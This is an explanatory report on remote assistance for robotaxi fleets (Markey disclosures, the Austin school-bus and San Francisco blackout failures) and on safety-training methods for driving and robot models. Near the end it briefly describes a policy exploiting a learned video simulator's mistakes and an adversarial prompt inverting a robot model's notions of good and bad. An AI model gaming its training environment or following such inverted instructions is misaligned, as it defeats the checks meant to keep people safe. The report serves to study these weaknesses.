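There is still a good case for keeping supervisors in vehicles under development, because the software fails often enough to hold their attention, and testing it on public roads without them would expose other people to every fault. Their successes also go largely unnoticed. Uber's supervisors told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, which the cars' software did not anticipate, and none of those encounters led to a federal investigation. Companies could make the role fairer and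 more effective by limiting shifts, checking attention in real time and leaving independent automatic braking switched on, so that one person's lapse is not enough to kill somebody.

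## Remote assistance for fleets of driverless vehicles

Once a company removes the test driver from a robotaxi, any human help has to come from a distance, usually as remote assistance. Remote agents don't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, because they only respond to requests. But this requires the car to request help when it needs it, and an available agent to give the right answer in time.

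In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. The published replies, which open with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), are the most detailed public account of the job.

### One request, from question to answer

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car's software requests assistance when a scene is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could continue on its own. An assignment program then looks for an available agent certified for the task, which can range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

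A remote agent needs enough information to understand a situation that began before they joined. Zoox's agents can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see the car's planned actions. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl, then send the agent a proposed plan. The agent can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area.

The agent's answer goes back to the car as advice, and the software checks it against current conditions. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent had suggested a route, but the car detected a cyclist about to enter its path and waited. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room. The agent then proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. After handling a request, an agent returns to the pool for the next one, which may come from a different city.

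If no remote assistant answers, the vehicle has to handle the situation without help. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, requires that a missing reply not affect safety, so a lorry might pull off the motorway. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to stop. Remote assistance therefore still depends on the automatic stop, which can cause problems if the vehicle stops in a bad place.

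### Where assistance becomes remote driving

Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff do not drive the vehicles, but Tesla's staff sometimes do. Tesla describes direct control as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and the software then caps the speed at 10 miles an hour.

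The speed cap limits the effect of network delay. If video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator and the command takes another 0.3 seconds to return, a car going 10 miles an hour moves 2.7 metres between the event and the response, not counting the operator's reaction time. At motorway speed, it would move about 18 metres in the same time.

A remote operator's view is limited even at low speed. *Guiding, not Driving*, by Tener and Lanir (2025), points out that a remote driver cannot feel the forces on the vehicle and has difficulty judging speed, depth and the slope of the road. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports from Tesla's filings with NHTSA that a Tesla stopped on a dead-end residential street in Houston, and a remote operator then drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 miles an hour. It was the first crash that Tesla had classified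 under a remote driver, but others had occurred during remote intervention in July 2025 and January 2026.

Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, and Tesla hasn't published how often its staff drive remotely. Three crashes would be a terrible record over 100 remote drives but a good one over 100,000.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets a specially trained agent prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo told Senator Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

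Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, rejects the industry's distinction between remote assistance and remote driving, arguing that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the useful question is whether the car and the remote person are acceptably safe together. The distinction still has engineering value. A car that accepts only advice can keep braking for pedestrians when the network is slow, and an intruder who got into the system could not steer it directly. But the distinction describes who operates the controls, and a person who never touches them can still cause a car to do something dangerous.

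### What the companies disclosed

The table combines information from the companies' letters with the delays given in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey), which draws on further correspondence. These are one-way signal delays, and they are typical values unless the table gives a worst case.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay | Where they work | Length of shift |
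|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Michigan | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Nevada | Not given |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | United States | Not given |
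| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas, California | About 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | Worst case 333 ms | United States | Not given |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the variation in delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledges that nobody has established such a threshold for remote assistance. Network delay is usually a small part of the total response time. If an agent in the Philippines needs ten seconds to study a scene and reply, the signals in both directions add half a second. That half second would matter a great deal to someone steering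 the car remotely, but hardly at all while the car is waiting beside a fallen branch.

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. About half of its agents are in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence, a clean record and training in local American road rules. The other companies require a US licence, although Motional makes exceptions for a few people who cannot get one because of a disability. Markey's staff object that a foreign licence doesn't show that an agent knows American traffic law. This concern is reasonable when agents answer questions about right of way or school buses, but much less so when they check whether a passenger has left a bag behind. Waymo reserves collisions and contact with police for a team based entirely in the United States.

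Training and rest also vary by company. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. May Mobility starts with simulations, then moves to supervised work with live vehicles, first off public roads and then on them. Its agents must take ten minutes off for every 75 they work, while Aurora's agents work 12-hour day or night shifts with lunch and other breaks. Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request and recertifies them every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to retrain.

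None of the companies disclosed how often their vehicles request help. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because so many requests resolve themselves, and that competitors could exploit the figure. The first point is fair, but a company could publish the number of answers that changed what a car did, which would be more informative. Markey also asked for that number, and the companies did not provide it.

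### The wrong answer in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way on the undivided five-lane road was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car, now stopped, sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo's right. An agent then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles had passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers, but there was no crash, according to the NTSB's preliminary account.

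Waymo had finished updating its software two months earlier to correct the priorities behind the school bus recall. This time the car stopped and sent a sensible question, but the human step of the safeguard failed.

Markey's staff asked whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so a foreign licence or a slow overseas connection is an unlikely explanation. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered no. One guess is that the question was ambiguous, since "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Another is that the agent saw traffic driving past and inferred that nobody needed to stop.

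All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. Such a check can work in cases like the cyclist example, where the car's sensors detected something about to enter the path the agent had suggested. In Austin the lane ahead was probably clear, so a check for collisions would have found no reason to reject the advice. The danger lay in what the flashing lights meant, and the software had requested help because it was unsure of their meaning. When a car's software requests help because it cannot judge a situation, it cannot use that same judgement to correct a wrong answer.

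Waymo could reduce the risk by having the car act on one agent's "yes" but require two agents to agree on "no". A mistaken "yes" only makes the car wait briefly, whereas a mistaken "no" sends it past children who may be about to cross. If each agent were wrong once in 100 times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. In practice, two people looking at the same unclear picture would often make the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller. The extra work should be manageable, because possible school buses are presumably a small share of all requests.

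### How many cars one agent serves

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for its 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,000 by October and that the company planned to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026.

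Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of its agents. If the number on duty were still 70, each would now serve 57 vehicles. At February's ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 467 agents on duty. Keeping that many on duty around the clock would take a staff of nearly 2,000, with each employee working about 40 hours a week. For 70 agents to serve 20,000 cars without getting busier, requests per car would have to fall by 85%. Waymo expects some decline, and told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially, but gave no figures.

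The February figures show that nobody is continuously driving Waymo's fleet by remote control. They are weaker evidence of how often the cars need help, though Human Progress, a website that documents improvements in living standards, takes them as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. The cars were driving four million miles a week, or about 23,800 an hour. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 fully occupied agents could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The true rate is probably much lower, because no sensible company would run its agents at full capacity, but the staffing figure alone cannot establish that.

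The ratio of vehicles to agents also depends on which vehicles are counted. Many of the 3,000 vehicles are charging or parked at any moment. Each Waymo agent covers about 340 miles of driving per hour. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, that is 17 moving cars per agent, compared with 43 when the whole fleet is counted.

According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. At that ratio, Waymo's October fleet would have needed more than 1,300 operators on duty. Compliance with such a rule is easy to check, but the ratio ignores how often the cars need help, so a company can't reduce the number of operators it must have by making cars that need less help.

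### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, but a car might also request confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to proceed.

Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes a "concentrated spike" in requests, and a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers on already congested streets.

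More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes during a blackout, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a public hearing the following March. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two of them. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

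The surge in requests from the cars also slowed Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters, the people who most needed cars moved. One response took almost an hour. The company eventually suspended its service, instructed the cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests three other things that may have gone wrong, which he labels as speculation. The blackout may have disabled the mobile network, preventing the cars from receiving answers. The agents may have sent advice that the cars kept rejecting. Or the software for sorting and assigning requests may have broken down under the load, so that delays grew faster than the shortage of agents would explain. Waymo's account of a spike and a backlog fits the third possibility best, though it doesn't show that the sorting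 software was at fault.

Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If a queue handles each car separately, the car at the back may get help first, even though it cannot move until the car in front does. Traffic officers routinely clear the front of a jam first. To do the same, an assignment program would need to treat the stopped cars as a group.

The stalling also calls the cars' Level 4 classification into question. Smith says Level 3 would arguably be more accurate if a car pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for an answer, in a way that a human driver would not. The standard's weak definition of a minimal risk condition leaves room for dispute, and Smith has spent four years trying to get a minimum requirement added to it.

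### Why average demand misleads

The following example shows how a remote assistance centre that keeps up with requests can become overwhelmed. The request rates and answer times are illustrative, because companies do not disclose the real ones.

Suppose a fleet normally sends 1,500 requests an hour and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer each. That is 45,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to occupy 12.5 agents. With 70 agents on duty, almost every request gets an immediate answer.

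A blackout then hits a city where 1,500 of the cars are driving. Each car reaches seven dark junctions an hour and asks for confirmation at every one. That adds 10,500 requests, for a total of 12,000 an hour. The agents can answer 8,400, so the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour.

| Requests per hour | Time per answer | Agents needed | Answers from 70 agents | Growth of backlog per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
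| 1,500 | 30 s | 12.5 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 8,400 | 30 s | 70 | 8,400 | 0 |
| 12,000 | 30 s | 100 | 8,400 | 3,600 |
| 12,000 | 45 s | 150 | 5,600 | 6,400 |

With 12,000 requests an hour and 30 seconds spent on each, a request made after one hour would wait about 26 minutes for an answer, and one made after two hours would wait about 51 minutes. If demand then returned to normal, the agents would need more than another hour to clear the backlog. The last row is probably more realistic, since a junction full of confused drivers takes longer to assess than an ordinary one.

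A company that staffed for average demand would have far too few agents during such a blackout. If a four-hour blackout happened once a month, it would raise the monthly average only from 1,500 requests an hour to about 1,560, which 13 agents could handle, but the company would need 100 agents during the blackout itself.

During a blackout, the cars' requests are correlated because the same event causes all of them. Ordinary random variation is much less of a problem. If the cars sent their usual 1,500 requests an hour independently of one another, the hourly total would nearly always stay between about 1,380 and 1,620, because busy moments for some cars would coincide with quiet ones for others. A larger fleet makes random variation relatively smaller but gives no protection against a shared cause, and cars that run the same software will all send the same request.

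Timing also seems to have mattered more than volume in San Francisco. If the cars had requested help at each of 7,000 dark signals and every answer had taken 30 seconds, 70 agents could have answered them all in 50 minutes. Either many requests came at once, or answers took far longer than 30 seconds, or something other than the number of agents caused the delay. The number of agents on duty that day is not public, so it's hard to be more definite.

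Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a system for dealing with urgent problems first. In the example, if 600 of the 12,000 hourly requests came from cars blocking ambulances or railway crossings, five agents could answer them without delay. The queue of other requests would still grow, and the cars waiting in it would still block the street.

The harm from a backlog of requests depends on what the waiting machines obstruct. A warehouse robot that cannot identify a parcel could request help from a remote operator, and if the reply took half an hour, the warehouse would lose output. A small delivery robot waiting on a narrow pavement might force a wheelchair user into the road. Both robots usually move slowly enough to stop within a short distance, so remote help suits them well, provided that someone has chosen where they wait.

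Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively and ask fewer questions. This is a better fix for blackouts than hiring 100 agents who would be idle on most days, but it does not cover other events that could make many cars ask for help at once, such as an earthquake or a failed map update. A more general safeguard would be for every car to clear the junction and park if no answer arrived within a set time, though a car in a jammed street might have nowhere to go.

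### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out. An industry consortium published voluntary guidance in 2023, covering the training of agents and the distinction between assistance and driving. In 2025, Waymo hired the testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its programme against that guidance. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that the programme complied. The audit came before both failures described above. An audit against guidance on how individual agents work would also not necessarily reveal a shortage of agents.

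California went further on 28 April 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles updated its rules in what the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls the most significant change since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. When public safety requires it, the department can now limit the size of a company's fleet or restrict where, how fast and in what weather it operates, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A cap on fleet size would directly address the problem of a company having more cars than its remote staff can support.

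From 1 July 2026, companies must also answer calls from police and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, and their vehicles must let officials at the scene talk to a remote operator, according to Particle News' *California lets police cite AV manufacturers for driverless car violations*. The 30-second limit covers the hotline that took almost an hour to respond during the blackout. It doesn't cover requests for help from the cars themselves, so a company could meet it by moving agents from those requests to the hotline. A quick answer also helps only if the person who picks up can get the car moved.

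Federal regulators have focused their pressure on the same problem. Walford reports that in July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, gave developers until the end of the month to fix their vehicles' repeated interference with first responders. On the Fourth of July, San Francisco had again needed tow trucks to clear Waymo cars from gridlock.

Regulators could instead test the whole system under heavy demand. A company would have to show that, in a simulated blackout with a stated number of cars, remote assistants answered urgent requests within a set time and cars that got no answer left the junction. Smith and Matt Wansley, another legal scholar, have called for emergency planning that considers lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and a shortage of crews to retrieve vehicles. San Francisco cannot do this planning by itself because Waymo would not tell the city's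 supervisors its ratio of operators to vehicles or when it would increase capacity.

### Handling several vehicles at once

Waymo's agents answer one request at a time, but a company could have each agent guide several cars at once. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Introducing ROADS* with 23 people and a simulated motorway. Between one and four cars approached road works they could not handle alone and all requested help at the same time. The participant had two minutes to get them through, while the cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions.

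Participants tried three methods: choosing from paths that the software suggested, clicking a series of points for the car to follow, and drawing the path with the mouse. They missed more requests as the number of cars increased, and with four cars they missed far more when drawing than with either of the other methods. Average workload, which participants rated on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four. The paths also strayed about 25% further from the centre of the lane.

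Choosing from suggested paths gave the fewest problems. It scored 82 out of 100 for usability, against 65 for clicking points and 58 for drawing. The participants were aged 18 to 28 and had no experience of the work, and there was no network delay, so the results are better evidence of how the methods compare than of how many cars a professional could manage. Choosing from suggested paths also depends on the software suggesting at least one good path.

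Tener and Lanir designed an interface around short commands such as "bypass from left" and "wait", and tested it with 14 experienced remote operators. Commands take less time than remote steering and work equally well for a minibus and a small car. The menu changes with the reason the car has stopped, which assumes that the car can usually identify the reason. It can do so when a branch blocks the road, but the interface would not have helped the Waymo cars that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, because a car that fails to detect a hazard does not request help with it.

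Software could watch for such cases and alert an agent before the car requests help. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model that reviews each car's planned path and scores the urgency of intervention from 0 to 10. A score of 5 means the plan is safe but inefficient, and 10 means immediate danger. Cars send about 40 kilobytes of data on lanes, nearby objects and the planned path, compared with 25 megabytes for raw camera images. The model also writes a short explanation so that an agent who switches to the car can quickly understand the scene.

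FleetAgent took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to prevent a sudden collision but fast enough to sort a queue. It misjudged the urgency in 12.1% of test cases, compared with 13.6% for the best general-purpose model that Peng and colleagues tested. They counted any underestimate as a misjudgement, but an overestimate only if it exceeded two points. An error rate of 12.1% is high for software that decides which vehicles wait. The model also receives only what the car has already detected, so its review would miss any pedestrian absent from the car's data. Peng and colleagues tested it on recorded driving scenes, with some deliberately faulty plans, but have not yet tried it with real operators.

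Agents' answers can also make later requests unnecessary. Motional turns paths that its agents have reviewed into training data, so after an agent guides one car round a badly parked van, the rest of the fleet may be able to pass similar obstacles without help. According to Motional's letter, about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026, after the company had improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles, the share was about 6%, though the letter does not show whether total requests fell.

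## Training the model to behave safely

When Motional trains its driving software on a path that a remote agent has reviewed, it changes the learned model, so the car may not need help the next time. Developers can also train a model to behave more safely using a person's demonstration, a numerical score, a choice between two attempts or a written principle. Each method produces a new version of the model, which then acts without further checks unless engineers keep a separate safeguard around it.

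### Learning from demonstrations and corrections

Imitation learning starts with recordings of an expert, such as a human driver or a person guiding a robot arm by remote control. The recordings pair sensor measurements with the expert's actions. A training program adjusts the model until it produces nearly the same actions from the same measurements.

The finished model still makes small errors, and each one moves the machine away from the expert's path. If a car drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb, its camera images no longer resemble the recordings, because the expert never drifted. Another error is then more likely, and the car drifts further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, express this as a bound:

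J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a task with T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and ε is the chance that the model chooses a wrong action in a situation the expert visited. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the task has 100 steps. A model that recovered immediately from every error would make 0.1 errors per task on average. If one error caused it to err at every later step, it would average about 5, and the bound allows up to 10. Doubling the length of the task would double the average of 0.1 but roughly quadruple the average of 5.

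The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects the expert's advice in the situations that the model gets itself into:

1. The expert performs the task, and developers train a first model on the recordings.
2. The model performs the task, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation it reached.
3. Developers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new model.
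4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the version that performs best in a validation test.

In the car example, the second round includes images taken 30 centimetres off course, each paired with the steering that brings the car back. Apart from a constant, the extra cost now grows only with uTε. Here ε is measured on the situations the models visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The value of u is small for a car that drifts in an empty lane, but large for a robot arm that pours water over a laptop, because the expert cannot undo the damage. The guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible mistakes. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

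Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in two video games, where a crash harms no one. On a real road, step 2 means letting a half-trained model drive. HG-DAgger has the expert take the wheel whenever the car gets into trouble, and adds only those stretches to the data. Michael Kelly and colleagues tried it in 2019 in a simulator and on a real car. SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict when the first is about to depart from the expert's choice, and gives the expert control at that point.

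HG-DAgger also depends on the supervisor paying attention. If the supervisor takes over late, the recording shows an emergency stop but not the earlier moment when gentle braking would have been enough.

### Reward with a limit on cost

In reinforcement learning, the machine tries actions and a program scores the results, so nobody has to demonstrate the task. Developers who want safe behaviour can add a second score, the cost, which might count collisions. Constrained reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that will

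maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

where E means the average over many runs and d is the budget for a run. With several kinds of cost, each can have its own budget, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes. Training programs usually turn the limit into a price λ, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies: E[total reward] − λ(E[total cost] − d)

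The program improves the policy using the current λ, then raises λ if the average cost was above d and lowers it if the cost was below. Suppose d is 1 and a robot can fetch a cup by a fast route with a reward of 10 and an average cost of 2, or by a careful route with a reward of 8 and an average cost of 0.5. The routes are equally attractive when 10 − 2λ = 8 − 0.5λ, which gives a λ of about 1.33. Below that value, the robot takes the fast route and exceeds the cost limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1.33, the robot switches to the careful route and stays under the limit, so λ falls again. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists such oscillation among the method's weaknesses.

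The limit applies to the average, which is a more serious weakness for safety. The table shows two policies that both meet a budget of 1.

| Policy | Cost of each of 999 runs | Cost of the remaining run | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |

Suppose policy A makes a robot lightly brush a door frame on every run, while policy B performs perfectly in 999 out of 1,000 runs but drives a heavy load into somebody in the remaining run. If B finishes its tasks slightly faster, the training program will select it. A fleet of 1,000 robots using B, each making ten runs a day, would have about ten severe accidents a day. Testing might not reveal the problem. If the accident has a one in 1,000 chance of happening on any run, a test of 200 runs has an 82% chance of containing none.

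Designers can instead limit the average cost of the worst 1% of runs. That average is 1 for policy A and 100 for policy B, so a limit of 10 would exclude B. But the training program can estimate the average only after enough of the rare bad runs have occurred.

### Cost limits for robot models

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to SPOC, a vision-language-action model trained entirely in simulation. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The researchers used 150,000 simulated indoor scenes and focused on hazards such as narrow corners, crowded fragile objects, knives balanced on table edges and active stoves. Their baseline was FLaRe, which trains the same kind of model for task success alone, and they set the limit on safety violations at 20% of the level where FLaRe had settled.

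| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch it | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, the total cost fell by 84% and the success rate rose slightly. The adjustable weight on the costs seems to matter, because a version of FLaRe that simply subtracted the costs from the reward succeeded at fetching only 45% of the time, with a cost of 18.2. The hazards in the training scenes mattered too. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in single rooms without hazards, the cost of finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and the success rate dropped to 64.5%.

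The researchers also gave the robots instructions that were practically impossible to carry out. FLaRe's robot kept bumping into things and had an average cost of 71.7. SafeVLA's robot tended to stop exploring after a while, and its average cost was 2.2. This is encouraging because a household robot will often receive instructions it cannot carry out.

The evidence on rare severe runs is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that their training eliminated runs with a cost above 10. This presumably describes the easier tasks, since the average cost for fetching was about 8. They also transferred a trained policy to a physical two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles while picking up objects, but they give no collision rate.

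A budget for the whole run does not identify the moments at which the robot is in danger. Tayal and Nambi therefore train a second model, called a critic, to estimate the worst moment still to come if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. If ℓ is a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, the critic estimates

V(s) = max over policies, min over future times, of ℓ

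apart from a discount for later times. A negative V(s) means that no way of acting will prevent a violation. This is close to the set of recoverable states in a Simplex monitor, except that the critic learns it from examples and may get it wrong. Where the critic rates the robot's action as safe, the training program considers only the reward. Elsewhere it considers only safety. The robot therefore doesn't have to give up speed in places where speed is harmless.

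To avoid measuring the margin by hand, the researchers have a vision-language model score every image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving towards it. They then calibrate these scores with one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

Tayal and Nambi compared their method with SafeVLA in five simulated settings, four of which used vision-language-action models for wheeled robots or an arm. They counted a run as successful only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. Their method raised the average success rate from 37% to 50%. Their results table shows a 55% drop in total cost, although their summary gives an average of 57%. The arm still succeeded in only 45% of runs, up from 34%. They plan to test the method on physical robots next.

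### Choosing between two successful runs

A robot can cause damage while successfully completing its task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 models in simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks against written rules. The rules include limits of 200 newtons on contact force, 15 degrees on the tilt of a carried object, and 5 millimetres on the movement of objects unrelated to the task. All fifteen tabletop models that succeeded in more than 90% of runs broke a rule in 18% to 28% of those runs.

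Greater skill did not make the models much safer either. In one group of five models for kitchen tasks, success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 49% and 52%. In a small trial with a physical arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe. Training for success alone evidently leaves much unsafe behaviour in place.

Preference training works on exactly this difference. Developers take two runs that began in the same position, label one as better, and train the model to make the better one more likely. The usual method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

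−log σ(β[Δ(safe run) − Δ(unsafe run)])

where Δ is the change in the logarithm of a run's probability since training began, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how closely the new model stays to the original. The loss falls as the safe run gains on the unsafe one.

Fan and colleagues adapted this method to π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model used in several of the filter tests. They recorded 1,600 runs, applied their rules, and found 607 pairs in which both runs succeeded but only one obeyed the rules. They then tested the retrained model in 200 simulated runs from new starting positions. The share of runs that broke a rule fell from 15.0% to 9.2%, and the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. These are averages over three rounds of training with different random seeds. In the best round, all runs succeeded and only 5.5% broke a rule, so chance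 noticeably affects how safe the finished model is.

The labels and the test scores came from the same rules, so the result shows that a model can learn written rules, but not how it would handle a hazard the rules don't mention.

### From injury reports to training examples

Software can calculate the tilt of a cup, but no simple formula captures a semantic hazard such as handing hot coffee to a toddler. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind produces examples of these hazards in bulk. The process starts with an ordinary photograph of a home or office, or with a hospital injury report. For a photograph, a vision-language model proposes a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it. The language model then writes several contexts for the scene, with good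 and bad instructions for each. Grasping the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot and wrong for a robot butler. The model also writes a rule that would prevent the harm.

The resulting collection, ASIMOV, contains about 2.9 million instructions, of which people have labelled only 1,140. Sermanet and colleagues also combine the rules into "constitutions", lists of principles that a model receives with each request. With the best constitution, the model agreed with human judgement in 84.3% of cases. An automatic procedure can improve a constitution by inventing situations that break a rule and then amending the rule. For one constitution, this raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

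A constitution in the prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but developers can also change them by training the model on the examples. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind did this with its reasoning model for robots. The trained model performed much like the general-purpose Gemini model on ordinary safety questions. But when an adversarial prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, training and constitutions both reduced the damage.

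*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models stay within the limits of a particular robot. A model might be told that each arm can carry 10 kilograms and that no object may weigh more than 20, then asked to point to the objects in a picture that the robot may lift. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke the stated constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

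The researchers then produced 200 training examples, each with a picture, a constraint and a worked answer. Each answer lists every object, marks whether it satisfies the constraint, and points at the permitted ones. They trained Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to reproduce these answers, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for pointing at a forbidden object. The retrained model broke constraints less often than any of the major models in the comparison, and its general pointing accuracy did not change significantly.

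This result, from only two hundred examples, is some of the best evidence that safety training can work with little data. But the same procedure generated the training and test examples, and the test used still pictures, so it did not measure whether a robot whose model points at the right box can also handle it safely. Google DeepMind (2026) has since introduced a benchmark for how models coordinate safety measures and resolve uncertainty while acting. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions and on a test of human proximity.

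### Rare events and end-to-end driving

In an end-to-end driving system, developers train the whole chain from sensor data to planned path together, so no separate program contains the rules for each situation. Axios' *Why robots need fences* describes Tesla's approach as teaching cars to drive almost anywhere instead of coding instructions for every street. Success depends on enough training data, but careful human drivers provide very few examples of recovering from dangerous situations.

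In 2016, Nvidia engineers found an easy way to create training examples that show a car how to recover from drifting. They mounted one camera in the centre of the windscreen and one on either side. During training, they treated the side cameras' images as views from a car that had drifted, and paired them with the steering that would bring it back. The car thus learned to correct its position without first having to drift.

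In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Waymo researchers took the idea further by altering recorded drives so that the car strayed from its lane or collided, and penalising those outcomes during training. They found that 30 million examples of good driving were not enough, even though their model received a tidy map of surrounding objects instead of raw images. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo combined imitation with reinforcement learning. In the hardest simulated scenes, their policy failed 38% less often than one trained by imitation alone.

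Simulation helps because even a large fleet encounters rare events slowly. If a hazard turns up once in a million miles, a fleet that drives four million miles a week records it about four times a week. Developers can turn each recording into thousands of variations with different speeds, positions and weather. They then have to balance emergencies with ordinary driving, since a model trained mostly on emergencies may brake for harmless objects. The simulated road users must also react realistically. If a simulated cyclist always follows the recorded path, however close the car comes, the model may learn to drive as if real cyclists won't react either.

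*SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the hand-built robot simulator with a video model that predicts what the cameras would record after each action and how likely a collision is. The robot can then practise without breaking anything. But a policy trained this way can exploit the video model's mistakes, for example by moving through an object the model failed to predict.

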